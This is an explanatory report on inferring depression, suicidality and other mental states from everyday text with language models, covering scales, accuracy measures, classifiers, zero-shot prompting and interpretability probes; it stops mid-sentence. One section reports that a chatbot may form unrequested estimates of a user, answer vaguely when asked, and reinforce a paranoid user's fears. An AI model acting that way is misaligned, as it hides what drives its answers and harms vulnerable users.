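# Inferring depression, suicidality and other mental states from ordinary text with language models

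## What it means to infer a mental state from text

Inferring a mental state means estimating a person's psychological condition, such as depression, distress or suicidal thinking, when the person has not stated it. This report covers inference from ordinary text, such as messages, posts, diary entries, interview transcripts and chatbot conversations. Before social media existed, psychologists used patients' essays and interviews to compare the wording of people with and without mental illness. Chancellor and De Choudhury (2020), in *Methods in predictive techniques for mental health status on social media*, dated the first attempts to predict mental health from social media to 2013 and found 75 such papers by the end of 2018. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have since removed most of the labor. Anyone can now give a general model a text and ask for an estimate without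 supplying training examples, which researchers call zero-shot use.

Take an invented message, sent to a relative on a Sunday evening:

> Sorry, missed lunch again. Kept meaning to get up and then it was four. Don't keep a plate for me next week, you all have a better time without me. Awake since three so I'd have been no use anyway.

The text contains no name and mentions no illness. Disclosure means what a writer says outright about their own condition, and this writer has disclosed a bad night, a day in bed and a low opinion of their own company. A reader might infer much more. Broken sleep, trouble getting started and feelings of worthlessness all appear on depression questionnaires, so a model would probably estimate that the writer is depressed, and the relative might too. But the same words could come from someone who has a new baby, works night shifts, has flu or is avoiding an uncle,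 and "no use anyway" may be a family joke.

A diagnosis needs information that the message doesn't contain. *The PHQ-9* (Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams, 2001) gives the usual rule for major depression, which requires at least five of nine symptoms on more than half the days of the past two weeks, including low mood or loss of interest. Thoughts of death or self-harm count if they occur at all. The clinician must then rule out physical causes, normal bereavement and a history of manic episodes. The message covers one day, though "again" suggests there were others, and touches on perhaps four of the nine symptoms.

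Exposure is what a reader or model can correctly recover from a text, whether or not the writer stated it. A message that leads a model to infer depression has exposed depression only if the writer is depressed. If the writer instead has a colicky baby, the message has exposed no depression, though the inference may still do harm if someone keeps it on file. Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, also distinguish what users communicate from what a system can recover, and they count an attribute as exposed only when the model's answer matches a known profile. Their "disclosure breadth" is a looser measure than its name suggests, because it counts every attribute for which the model found evidence, including hints.

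### Who the writer is and what the writer is like

Attribute inference means estimating a trait of a writer, such as age, occupation or depression, whether or not anyone knows who the writer is. Mental-state inference is one kind of attribute inference. De-identification means removing or replacing names, dates, places and other details that point to a person. Re-identification means finding out who wrote a de-identified text, or whom it describes.

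Inference concerns what a writer is like, whereas de-identification and re-identification concern who the writer is. A cousin who was at the lunch could identify the writer of the Sunday message without any psychological insight. A stranger could not identify the writer, but could estimate the writer's mood about as well as the cousin's chatbot could. An editor told to de-identify the message would find almost nothing to delete, because the signs of low mood are in the details about sleep and the plate, and in the apology. Wang and colleagues conclude that removing explicit identifiers does not make a mental-health conversation meaningfully private, though they tested this on synthetic conversations between two language models, not on real users.

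A stranger who infers an anonymous writer's age, job and region has fewer people to search through to identify the writer. Once somebody works out the name, any inference about the writer's mental state becomes an inference about a known person.

Who asks also matters. If the relative pastes the message into a chatbot and asks whether the sender is depressed, the answer is a third-party inference, meaning an estimate about someone other than the person requesting it. The sender takes no part in the exchange and may never learn of it.

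### What studies try to predict

The meaning of a claim that a model "detects depression" depends on what the researchers used as the correct answer. Often this is a person's score on a self-report scale, a questionnaire that people complete about themselves. Three such scales recur in this field.

| Scale | What people rate | Points per question | Total | Usual reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 | Nine symptoms of depression over two weeks | 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day) | 0–27 | 5 mild, 10 moderate, 15 moderately severe, 20 severe |
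| PHQ-8 | The same, without the question on thoughts of death or self-harm | 0 to 3 | 0–24 | 10 or more suggests current depression |
| K6 | Six feelings over 30 days: nervous, hopeless, restless, too depressed to cheer up, everything an effort, worthless | 0 (none of the time) to 4 (all of the time) | 0–24 | Under 5 low, 5–12 moderate, 13 or more serious distress |

Ehnsiö, Tiikkaja and Pellas (2026) explain in *The Kessler 6 psychological distress scale (K6) in swedish* that the K6 measures distress common to both depression and anxiety. Predicting K6 scores well is therefore not enough to show that a model detects depression.

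A high PHQ score is not a diagnosis either. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* pools 100 studies and 44,503 people. The median PHQ-9 score was 13 for people with major depression and 3 for those without it, but a quarter of the people with major depression scored below the usual cut-off of 10. People without major depression can also score 10 or more. *The PHQ-8 as a measure of current depression in the general population* (2009) reports a US telephone survey in which only 49.7% of the people who scored 10 or more met the questionnaire's own rule for major depressive disorder, and no interviewer checked whether those people had the disorder.

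A clinician's rating is a different target, because an observer scores the person after an interview, often on the Montgomery–Åsberg Depression Rating Scale. Observers make their own errors. Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, describes a 1971 study in which American and British psychiatrists watched the same videotaped interviews and disagreed. Psychiatry responded with explicit criteria and structured interviews.

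A medical record contains a diagnosis only if the person sought care and a clinician recognized the condition and entered the code. Someone who was ill but never saw a doctor therefore counts as healthy.

Researchers also use self-declared diagnoses, which they find by searching for posts such as "I was diagnosed with depression." One Reddit dataset, described in *AI Models for Depressive Disorder Detection and Diagnosis* (2025), holds the posting histories of 9,921 people who made such a statement and 107,316 controls. This method produces large samples with little effort, but Weerasinghe, Morales and Greenstadt (2019), in *Because... I was told... so much*, point out that people who announce a diagnosis may differ in personality from people who keep it to themselves. *Machine learning of language use on Twitter reveals weak and non-specific predictions* adds that people who announce a diagnosis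 are probably not the undiagnosed people a screening tool is meant to find, and that they may post more about their illness, in which case a model could score well by detecting the topic. The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. Weerasinghe and colleagues deleted the tweets about mental health from their data and saw no significant drop in accuracy, but the Twitter paper cites other work in which separating mental health content from other content made accuracy substantially worse.

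This weakness affects most of the research on social media. He, He and Liu (2026), in *Mental Health Risk Detection From Social Media Text Data*, reviewed 136 studies and found that 76.5% took their correct answers from proxies on the platform (community membership, keywords, hashtags and self-descriptions). Another 14.0% combined automatic labeling with human checks, 5.1% relied on questionnaires, and 4.4% relied on clinical or administrative records.

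Claims about predicting suicidality need particularly careful wording because studies predict different outcomes. Chancellor and De Choudhury list studies that predict whether a person has suicidal thoughts now, will develop them, or will attempt suicide. A questionnaire can assess current suicidal thoughts, but researchers can confirm a later attempt only by following people over time, and many people with suicidal thoughts never attempt suicide. Even two instruments given to the same patients can produce very different results. *Utility of PHQ-2, PHQ-8 and PHQ-9 for detecting major depression* cites a study of 841 patients with depression in which the ninth PHQ-9 question marked 41.1% as at risk of suicide, while a scale built for suicide risk marked 13.4%. A model trained to reproduce the ninth question's results would learn to mark people as at risk just as broadly.

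### How studies report accuracy

Most of the measures come from one small table of counts. Kroenke and colleagues had a mental health professional interview 580 primary-care patients without seeing their PHQ-9 scores, which gives these results for a cut-off of 10:

| | Major depression | No major depression | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored 10 or more | 36 | 67 | 103 |
| Scored under 10 | 5 | 472 | 477 |
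| Total | 41 | 539 | 580 |

The base rate is how common the condition is among the people tested: 41 of 580, or 7%. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags: 36 of 41, or 88%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the test leaves unflagged: 472 of 539, also 88%. Positive predictive value, or precision, is the share of flagged people who have the condition: 36 of 103, or 35%. So a questionnaire that is right about 88% of each group is wrong about most of the people it flags, which follows from the low base rate. (About half of the 67 false alarms had some other depressive disorder. With "any depression" as the target, they would count as successes.)

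F1 is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value, and here it is 0.50. It can be high simply because most of the people tested have the condition. Tieleman, Bell and colleagues (2026), who all work for the company behind the app they studied, report an F1 of 0.92 in *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue* for a model that estimates PHQ-9 scores from users' conversations. Flagging every user would have given an F1 of 0.89, because 80% of the people in the test scored 10 or more. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is misleading when the condition is rare. *Problem gambling, associations with comorbid health conditions, substance use, and behavioural addictions* cites an accuracy of 92% for the K6 at its cut-off of 13, but a sensitivity of only 36%, so it misses nearly two-thirds of the people with serious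 mental illness.

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The PHQ-9 reached 0.95 in the interview study, so it would give the person with the condition the higher score in 95 of 100 such pairs.

AUC does not use a cut-off, so it cannot show how many people a system will flag. Lin compared two language models, with AUCs of 0.81 and 0.80, on interviews in which about 30 of every 100 people screened positive on the PHQ-8. Per 100 people, one model would flag 24 and miss 14 of the 30 who screened positive, while the other would flag 80 and miss one.

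Some studies estimate the score itself and are evaluated with two other measures. Correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, measures how closely the estimates and the true scores rise and fall together. Mean absolute error is the average distance between the estimate and the true score. If three people score 5, 10 and 15 on the PHQ-9 and a model estimates 10, 15 and 20, the correlation is 1, but the mean absolute error is 5 points, which puts all three people in the wrong severity band. Tieleman and colleagues report a correlation of 0.67 and a mean absolute error of 3.98 points on the PHQ-9's 27-point range.

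### The questions to ask, in order

A reviewer should first establish what is being inferred, such as a score of 10 on the PHQ-8 or membership of a depression forum, because an accuracy figure can't be interpreted until the target is clear. The reviewer should then check how well the model infers it, by comparing its sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value at the cut-off used in practice with those of a trivial rule such as flagging everyone.

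The third question is whom the estimate is about, which covers both the people in the study and the person being judged. An estimate that works among users of a mental-health app, most of whom have high scores, may work badly among job applicants. Weissman, Pratt and colleagues (2015), in *Serious Psychological Distress Among Adults*, estimated that 3.3% of US adults had a K6 score of 13 or more, far below the 80% base rate in the app study.

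Tieleman and colleagues distinguish language that a clinical assessment elicits from language that people produce in everyday life. In an assessment, the person answers questions about mood and sleep, and usually a score already exists, so an automated estimate adds little. It would add most where nobody has asked about symptoms, as in messages like the Sunday one, but the writer may say almost nothing about them there.

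The fifth question is what the inference will be used for, since a false alarm that leads to a kind phone call does less harm than one that leads to a refused insurance policy. A reviewer needs those answers before deciding the last question, whether a model should make the inference at all. Accuracy does not settle that question, because even if a model is right about the sender of the Sunday message, it could still be wrong to tell the sender's employer.

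## How a model gets from ordinary writing to a mental state

A text can reveal its writer's mental state through its subject matter and wording. Content signs are what a person writes about, such as sleep, work, isolation or hopelessness. Style signs are how they write, including how often they use "I", negative words and absolutist words (words that allow no exceptions, like "never" and "always"), and how much they hedge or repeat things. This report also counts the hour of writing as a style sign, though it comes from the timestamp. Some signs are both content and style, such as "tired", which is a symptom and a negative word.

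Suppose someone posts this invented paragraph at ten past three in the morning:

> Still up. I never went in today, I just sat on my bed with my notes and read the same page till it got dark. I always thought I'd be good at this. Everyone else has moved on and I'm still setting a cup out for her. Maybe it'll be better after the 14th, probably not. I'm so tired. I'm so, so tired.

| Sign | What it might suggest | What else could explain it |
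|---|---|---|
| Awake at 3:10, "so tired" | Insomnia, fatigue | Exam week, or a clock set to another time zone |
| "read the same page till it got dark" | Poor concentration | A long day of revision |
| "never went in today" | Withdrawal, absolutist wording | Dialect: in parts of Britain "I never went" just means "I didn't go" |
| "Everyone else has moved on" | Isolation, absolutist wording | An accurate account of a family some months after a death |
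| "still setting a cup out for her" | Low mood | Grief |
| "Maybe", "probably not" | Hopelessness, hedging | A realistic view of an exam on the 14th |
| Nine first-person words in 63 | Self-focus | Fiction with a first-person narrator |
| "I'm so tired. I'm so, so tired." | Going over the same thought | Emphasis, or a story's rhythm |

If the paragraph opens a short story, all of these signs belong to a character and none of them bears on the author.

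### How large the style effects are

The best-known stylistic sign of depression is heavy use of first-person singular pronouns. Tølbøll (2019), in *Linguistic features in depression*, explains it with a theory from 1987. According to the theory, a person who loses something central to their self-esteem, such as a parent or partner, turns their attention inward, and in depression it stays there. Ordinary grief should then also increase the use of these pronouns for a while.

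People who use "I" and other first-person singular pronouns more often tend to be slightly more depressed. *A Meta-Analysis of Correlations Between Depression and First Person Singular Pronoun Use* (Edwards and Holtzman, 2017) pooled 21 correlations, many of them unpublished, from 3,758 people and found a correlation of 0.13 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.16). That accounts for less than 2% of the variation in depression scores. In 100 random pairs of people, the one who says "I" more would be the more depressed of the two about 54 times, compared with 50 by chance.

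The link between "I" and depression also depends on what people are talking or writing about. *Depression, negative emotionality, and self-referential language* (2018), an analysis of 4,754 people from six labs, found a correlation of 0.10 overall and none when the subject was impersonal. A general tendency toward negative emotion explained most of the correlation, so "I" is more a marker of proneness to distress than of depression. Tuck, Zhu and Thompson (2026), in *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features*, asked 457 students to write for three minutes about either their saddest or their happiest experience. Use of "I" correlated with depressive symptoms at 0.15 in the sad accounts and not at all in the happy ones. Someone who mostly posts good news may therefore not use "I" more than other people do, even if they are severely depressed.

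Language and gender also complicate the link between frequent use of "I" and mental illness. *Automated Speech Analysis for Screening and Monitoring Bipolar Depression* reports no such link among Korean patients, perhaps because all of them had bipolar disorder, or because Korean speakers often leave out the word for "I". *Linguistic Variables and Gender Differences Within a Messenger-Based Psychosocial Chat Counseling Service* reports that frequent use of "I" went with psychiatric symptoms among young people using the service, but female users also used it more than male users did, so a model could score gender as illness. The link also does not hold across racial groups.

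Emotion words do somewhat better. Tølbøll's pooled correlations with severity were 0.12 for negative words and −0.21 for positive ones. The effects were larger when depressed people were compared with healthy controls. Depressed people used more negative words (by 0.72 standard deviations), more first-person pronouns (0.44) and fewer positive words (0.38). Given one depressed and one non-depressed person, even the largest of these differences would identify the depressed one only about 70 times in 100, compared with 95 for the PHQ-9 in the interview study by Kroenke and colleagues. *Detecting depression in speech using verbal behavior analysis* found that depressed speakers from Northern Ireland, Italy and Russia also had a more negative tone, and that they used fewer words overall and fewer long ones.

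*In an Absolute State* (Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone, 2018) compared posts by more than 6,400 members of 63 internet forums. Absolutist words made up 0.97% of the text in control forums, 1.45% in depression forums and 1.80% in forums on suicidal thoughts. The paper's averages and standard deviations imply an effect size of about 0.5 between individual writers for depression, far below the reported figure of more than 3, which would separate the groups almost completely. A 100-word post would contain about one absolutist word for a typical control and one and a half for a typical member of a depression forum. The rate was also high in recovery forums, where people write after they feel their depression has lifted, so it can't show whether an episode is current or past.

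Nobody in the forum study had a clinical assessment. Bauer, Gerczuk and colleagues (2026), in *Absolutist word usage in spoken language as a marker of depression*, gave 144 German speakers diagnostic interviews, then recorded them three times a day for two weeks. Absolutist words made up 2.12% of the speech of people with clinical depression and 1.60% of the speech of people who had never been depressed. Among those with raised symptoms, however, using more absolutist words was associated with a *less* depressed mood at that moment and a more depressed mood 12 to 24 hours later. A model that infers someone's current mood from words like "never" and "always" could therefore mistake a better mood for a worse one.

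### Counting words against a dictionary

Psychologists first automated this work by counting words. The usual program is Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC). Its makers compile a word list for each category, and the program calculates the percentage of a text's words that appear on each list. The first-person list includes "I", "I'm", "me", "my" and "myself". Researchers then compare these percentages with questionnaire scores or between groups.

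Nine of the 63 words in the invented paragraph (14%) are on the first-person list. Tuck and colleagues' students averaged 10.5% when they described a sad event, so 14% is high but not unusual. Three words ("never", "always" and "everyone") are absolutist, or 4.8%, which is more than three times the average in the depression forums. If "never" is only dialect, the figure drops to 3.2%. Researchers set minimum lengths so that one word doesn't matter this much. Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone, for example, took only posts of at least 100 words.

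Counting ignores context. The "good" in "I always thought I'd be good at this" counts as a positive word, although the sentence is about disappointment. Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone corrected for the most common errors by counting phrases such as "not completely", "almost completely" and "hello everyone" and subtracting them, but no such list covers everything. A dictionary count also leaves out the cup and the 14th, which a human reader would notice first. But counting always gives the same text the same score, and anyone can check which words produced it.

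### Training a classifier

Counting words requires someone to decide in advance which words matter. In the next approach, a program learns this from examples. Researchers collect texts from people whose condition they think they know and turn each person's text into numbers. They then fit a classifier, a formula that weights each number so that the total separates people with the condition from people without it, and apply the same weights to text from new writers.

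Weerasinghe and colleagues trained a classifier on tweets from 327 people who had announced a depression diagnosis and from matched controls. It used features based on individual words, clusters of related words, grammatical patterns and topics. The researchers found signs in writing style that earlier work had not linked to depression, including more frequent use of "and", "because" and intensifiers such as "so" and "much". The depressed group also wrote "lol" less often.

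The same freedom lets a classifier learn patterns unrelated to illness. After the researchers removed tweets about mental health, "ebola", "basketball" and "5sos" (a pop-rock band) were still among the 20 most informative words. The tweets dated from the Ebola outbreak, and a classifier trained on them would still rely on "ebola" when applied to later text. The researchers also found that some people the classifier had wrongly flagged simply shared a military background, or an interest in music or sports, with the diagnosed group.

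Text embeddings replaced most of this counting. An embedding is a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands, that a language model computes from a whole passage. Passages with similar meanings get similar numbers, as do "still up" and "can't sleep", although they share no words. Researchers still train a classifier on labeled writers, as they did with word counts.

Given the invented paragraph, such a classifier could use the sleeplessness, the unread page and the cup, as well as the general tone. It would not use the time of posting unless someone added it as a separate input. The labels it was trained on limit it more than its inputs do. If many of the depressed writers in the training set were students, the classifier might count revision notes as evidence of depression. A reviewer would struggle to notice this because the individual numbers in an embedding don't correspond to named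 features. Embeddings can also contain information about traits that a chatbot would decline to state.

### Asking a general model

Zero-shot use needs no labeled writers. Someone asks a general model, for example, what the writer would score on the PHQ-8. The model can answer because it learned to predict the next word across an enormous amount of text, and the next word depends partly on who is writing. After "I was up all night again with", a new parent might well write "the baby" and a student "my essay". A model makes fewer errors if it picks up the writer's circumstances from earlier sentences, so training favors internal calculations that track them. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) adds that developers then train chatbots toward answers that people rate highly, which also favors tracking the user, because answers that suit the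 particular user tend to get better ratings.

Researchers tested this in 2024 with essays from old dating profiles. They gave GPT-3.5-turbo about 300 words by each person, along with a few examples that mainly showed it how to format its answers. It was right about gender for 86% of people, ethnicity for 82% and college education for 79%. Guesses based only on how common each answer was would have been right for 50%, 60% and 56%, respectively. The researchers had already excluded profiles that contained gendered words. Excluding them lowered accuracy by only two percentage points, so the model was mostly using indirect signs.

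The model identified sexual orientation correctly only 67% of the time, whereas labeling everyone straight would have been right 93% of the time. It did worse because it labeled straight people as having minority orientations. Depression also affects only a minority of people in most groups, so the same kind of error is likely there. However, none of the traits in the experiment was a mental state, and people's education probably affects their writing more consistently than their mood does.

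Lee, Han and Woo (2026), in *Interpretable depression assessment using a large language model*, tested the approach on depression, using transcripts of interviews with a virtual interviewer. A general model rated each person from 0 to 10 on 23 questions: eight about symptoms, five about language and ten about distorted thinking, such as catastrophizing. A simple formula, fitted to 140 of the interviews, then turned the ratings into a PHQ-8 score. Only this last step was trained. The method had a lower average error than asking the model for the score directly (2.91 points against 3.51).

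The eight symptom ratings alone gave an error of 2.97, almost as low as with all 23 ratings, while the five language ratings alone gave 3.40. This suggests that most of the usable information in these interviews was in the content. Ordinary messages may contain much less of it, since no interviewer has prompted it.

A general model also handles style differently from a dictionary. Lee and colleagues asked the model to rate how self-focused each person's language was, and the ratings did not track the share of first-person words. The model seems to have rated how self-absorbed each person sounded overall. That may be reasonable to measure, but then the findings on pronouns can't support the ratings. Small changes in the request also matter. Rewording the same 23 questions raised the error from 2.91 to 3.22.

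Given the invented paragraph, a general model can connect the notes with the 14th and suggest an exam, or read the cup as a sign of bereavement. It can also recognize the dialect and use the time if the request includes it. No other method so far could put the competing explanations into words. But the model can't choose between them if the paragraph doesn't contain enough evidence, and it can't express that uncertainty when asked for only a single score. Its explanation also doesn't show how it reached the score. Lee and colleagues cite evidence that models' explanations of their own decisions often don't match the process that produced them.

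### Searching a long message history

A person's other messages may explain a bleak paragraph. Someone who wrote "funeral's on Tuesday" three weeks earlier may be grieving, and someone who wrote "here's chapter one, be nice" may be sharing fiction. A month of messages can be too long and scattered for a model to use well in one pass, so researchers have it gather evidence first and then answer questionnaire items.

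In *Seeing Is Not Knowing*, Ding, Zelazny and colleagues (2026) built two versions of this for the Instagram messages of 80 teenagers with a history of depression or suicidal thoughts and behaviors. The teenagers had donated their messages, and software had removed names and other identifiers. The researchers used only messages from a 30-day window, to match the period the questionnaires covered.

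Their first version works like a search engine:

1. Software cuts the messages into passages of about 1,300 characters and indexes them by embedding and by keyword.
2. For each questionnaire item, it looks for relevant passages. Teenagers rarely write in the language of questionnaires, so the researchers also had a model draft everyday templates to search with, such as someone being unable to sleep because they keep doing something.
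3. A model reads the passages, up to 24 for each questionnaire, and picks the answer it expects the teenager gave.

In the second version, the model works from notes. Software ranks conversations by how many messages they contain, how recent they are and how much of the text the teenager wrote, and keeps the top 25. The model turns each conversation into a note of quotations, counts and dates, then merges the notes into a standard form with headings such as comfort, conflict and late-night activity. Under one heading, it records whether the evidence is sufficient. It then uses the completed form to answer the questionnaire.

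Everyday templates and structured notes each raised the share of exactly right answers by three to four percentage points over simpler versions. They helped most with events that leave a trace, such as blocking someone or sending hostile messages. The templates made estimates of the overall social support score less accurate. A search for support finds kind messages, and the models treated these as proof that the teenager felt supported, often contradicting the teenager's own answers. Ding and colleagues likewise note that messages sent at night show that someone was awake, but not that the phone made them lose sleep.

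Retrieval can therefore mislead in a way a single text can't. A search for sleep problems in the invented writer's history would return every message sent after midnight but nothing about the nights when the writer slept. Ten such messages look like a pattern, even if they were all sent during exam week. Much of the evidence also comes from other people, since the teenagers wrote only 32% of the messages in their archives. None of the eight questionnaires was a depression scale, so the study tests the method on related experiences such as bullying, sleep disturbance and belonging.

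### Estimates that nobody requested

If training rewards a model for inferring things about a text's writer, the model may estimate a user's mental state without being asked. Researchers look for such estimates in the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. The basic tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from the activations. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) used probes to detect the emotion in a text and found that the signal had formed by about the middle layers of the models. In a small Llama model with 16 layers, it peaked at layer 10. However, the emotion a passage expresses may be a character's rather than the writer's, or may last only a few hours.

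Probes for user traits appeared in 2024, and the best were right 94% to 98% of the time about age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The users in the training conversations were characters played by a language model. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) re-examined the claim that models represent their users' demographics, along with three other influential claims based on probes, and argued that a probe's score means little without knowing how well the text alone predicts the same thing. By that standard, some of the four claims held up, while the text largely explained the results behind others. A high score alone therefore can't establish that a model represents its user rather than just passing along the words it has read.

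Choi and colleagues avoid part of this problem by testing whether the estimate affects what the model does. They ended real conversations with an indirect request, such as one for a made-up Wikipedia biography of the user, and recorded which gender the model assigned to the user. They also trained a decoder, a second model that answers questions about the first one's activations. The decoder's answer matched the gender the model assigned 73% of the time. It matched the user's actual gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% when the researchers asked the model directly. With some decoder designs, they could also alter the activations so that the model's later answers changed to match. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, have since trained decoders to predict a model's behavior more generally.

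Choi and colleagues open with the example of a chatbot that infers a user is paranoid and then reinforces the user's fears, but their test on real conversations covered only gender. The test doesn't establish whether models hold similar estimates of depression. It does show that asking a chatbot directly about its user's mood is a poor check, because the chatbot may answer vaguely and still act on an estimate of that mood.

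## Accuracy on interviews, diaries and patient writing

Researchers often test models on text that people produced for an assessment or wrote as patients. Mental states are easier to infer from this text than from ordinary text. Interviewers ask about symptoms such as poor sleep, so the transcript covers the same symptoms as the questionnaire whose score the model has to predict. Many of the people are also ill, so a model that labels a large share of them as ill will often be right.

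Ishikawa and Duke (2026), in *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks*, measured how much talk of symptoms affects a text classifier's scores. They had a language model pick out the passages that dealt most and least with symptoms in interviews with 275 people. A trained text classifier then scored both kinds of passage. On average, its estimated probability of depression was 0.42 higher for the symptom-heavy passages, although the same person was speaking in both. A classifier that used only the sound of the voice gave both nearly the same score. Talk of symptoms is legitimate evidence in a clinic, but a classifier that relies on it has not found signs of depression that are present regardless of topic.

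### The pooled results

Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning*, reviewed studies that estimated depression from adults' own speech or writing and checked the estimates against a questionnaire or diagnosis. They excluded studies based only on social media, partly because their labels are unreliable. They found 123 eligible publications and pooled results from 50 independent studies, though few of these studies reported every measure.

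| Measure | Pooled result | 95% confidence interval | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.76–0.83 | 43 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.78 | 0.72–0.83 | 28 |
| Sensitivity | 0.76 | 0.68–0.83 | 33 |
| AUC | 0.79 | 0.70–0.85 | 14 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.71 | 0.63–0.78 | 16 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so people with and without depression count equally however many there are of each. Ordinary accuracy counts every person once, which lets the larger group dominate. Models usually do better on the larger group, and accuracy then comes out higher than balanced accuracy. (Part of the gap between 0.80 and 0.71 may also arise because the two figures come from different sets of studies.)

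The effect is easiest to see in individual studies. Fisher and colleagues list de Hond's study of emails from cancer patients to their care teams, Shin's study of diaries and Oh's study of psychiatric interviews. The last column below gives the accuracy of always giving the more common answer.

| Text | Share depressed | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy | Trivial rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
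| Cancer patients' emails | 3% | 0.13 | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Diary entries | 17% | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Psychiatric interviews | 78% | 0.96 | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

The email model has the highest accuracy of the three but is almost useless, because it misses 87% of the depressed patients. (The review's table gives its positive predictive value as 0.925, which repeats the accuracy figure, but the F1 of 0.091 implies a value of about 0.07.) The interview model flags nearly everyone as depressed. The pooled positive predictive value of 0.78 would be much lower in the general population, where depression is less common.

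Accuracy was highest for structured clinical interviews (0.84), followed by text messages and chats (0.79), answers to open-ended questions (0.75) and conversations with therapists (0.70, based on two studies). When Fisher and colleagues tested the studies' characteristics one at a time, only the source of the text predicted accuracy, explaining 13.6% of the variation between studies. Older classifiers and those built on transformers, the design behind today's language models, both reached an accuracy of 0.81.

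Fisher and colleagues ran the standard checks for publication bias and found little sign of it. Those checks can detect a lack of small published studies with weak results, but not a bias that raises every study's result. The review may have such a bias, because Fisher and colleagues used the best model from each study that reported several, which makes the pooled 0.80 an average of best results. The studies' results also varied far more than chance would explain, so 0.80 is a poor forecast for any particular clinic.

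The choice of comparison group may account for some of these differences. The review's table lists an accuracy of 0.99 for a study by Smirnova that distinguished 124 Russian patients with depression from 77 healthy people. It lists 0.68 for a study by Tao that used ChatGPT to distinguish 64 Chinese patients with depression from 75 with anxiety. The two studies also differ in many other ways. Clinicians more often need to distinguish depression from anxiety than from good health.

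### Sentence completions and diaries

In a sentence-completion test, a patient finishes a series of half-written sentences. Lho, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models and Text Embeddings for Detecting Depression and Suicide*, used 50-sentence tests from 1,064 psychiatric patients aged 18 to 39 at a hospital in Seoul. They replaced names and other identifiers in 61 of the 52,627 answers. The first detection target was at least moderate depression on a self-report scale, which 76% of the patients had. The second was "high risk of suicide", defined as a score of 15 or more out of 38 on a questionnaire about suicidal thoughts in the past week. The study did not test whether the models could predict later attempts. Of the 882 patients who completed this questionnaire, 47% scored that high.

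The models did better with the 16 sentences about patients' views of themselves than with those about family, gender or other people. Given the sentences about the self and no labeled examples, GPT-4o had an AUC of 0.72 for depression and 0.73 for suicide risk. Adding four labeled examples changed these to 0.75 and 0.72. The best classifiers trained on embeddings reached 0.84 and 0.74. The 0.84 is the highest of 12 combinations of embedding and classifier, all scored on about 213 patients, and its confidence interval runs from 0.78 to 0.90.

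GPT-4o answered only yes or no, so its AUC equals its balanced accuracy. Its AUC of 0.72 and accuracy of 81% imply that it flagged about 90% of the patients with depression and 46% of those without. Its accuracy was about five percentage points higher than the 76% that flagging every patient would have achieved. The gain was larger for suicide risk, where its accuracy was 73%, compared with 53% for calling everyone low-risk.

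Diaries are closer to ordinary writing. *Using Large Language Models to Detect Depression From User-Generated Diary Text Data*, the diary study in the table above, used 428 entries written by 91 people. The figures in the table are for a version of GPT-3.5 that the researchers had trained further on diary entries, and it missed about a third of the depressive ones. Morales Gil, Marti-Estevez and colleagues (2026) report in *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment* that GPT-3.5 without this training had a sensitivity of 0.93 and a balanced accuracy of 0.84, which means it wrongly flagged about a quarter of the non-depressive entries. Detecting 9 and 13 of 14 depressive entries would give these two sensitivities, so the difference between the versions may be only four entries.

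The labels are a larger problem. At the start, 85 of the writers completed the PHQ-9, and 26 scored 10 or more. A PHQ-9 score covers the previous two weeks, whereas a diary entry may cover one good day. If someone with a high score wrote "I feel better" four or five days later, a psychiatrist labeled that entry non-depressive. This is a sensible reading, but it means the labels were based partly on the same text the model classifies. A model can match such a label by recognizing the words "I feel better", and we can't tell from the study how often it would recognize an improvement that the writer did not mention.

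### Interviews with a virtual interviewer

More than half of the results that Fisher and colleagues reviewed (73 of 129) come from one family of interview datasets. The original, DAIC-WOZ, contains 189 interviews with veterans and members of the public in the Los Angeles area. Each person sat alone and talked for 5 to 20 minutes with Ellie, an animated figure on a screen. A human operator in another room chose what Ellie said from 191 fixed prompts. The interview began with neutral questions, moved on to symptoms of depression and post-traumatic stress, and ended with lighter questions. Everyone had completed the PHQ-8 beforehand, and 30% scored 10 or more. An extended version, E-DAIC, added 86 interviews in which software controlled Ellie.

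Lee and colleagues' method turns a model's ratings on 23 questions into a PHQ-8 score. Its mean absolute error was 2.91 points on 46 people kept out of training. Earlier text-based methods had errors of 3.46 to 3.80. On the 86 newer interviews, Lee and colleagues' method had an error of 2.86.

The PHQ-8 is scored out of 24. A model that rates three of the eight symptoms one step too high (say, "several days" instead of "not at all") overestimates the score by 3 points, enough to move someone from 8 to 11 and across the cut-off. With the average error, a model can distinguish people with few symptoms from people with many, but it can't reliably tell which side of the cut-off someone is on if their score is near it.

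As a control, Lee and colleagues replaced the 23 questions with questions about topics such as politics, music and food, and the error rose to 5.12. That is roughly the error expected from a model with no useful information about the person's mood, so the original questions reduced the error by a little over 40%.

Simpler methods do less well on the same interviews:

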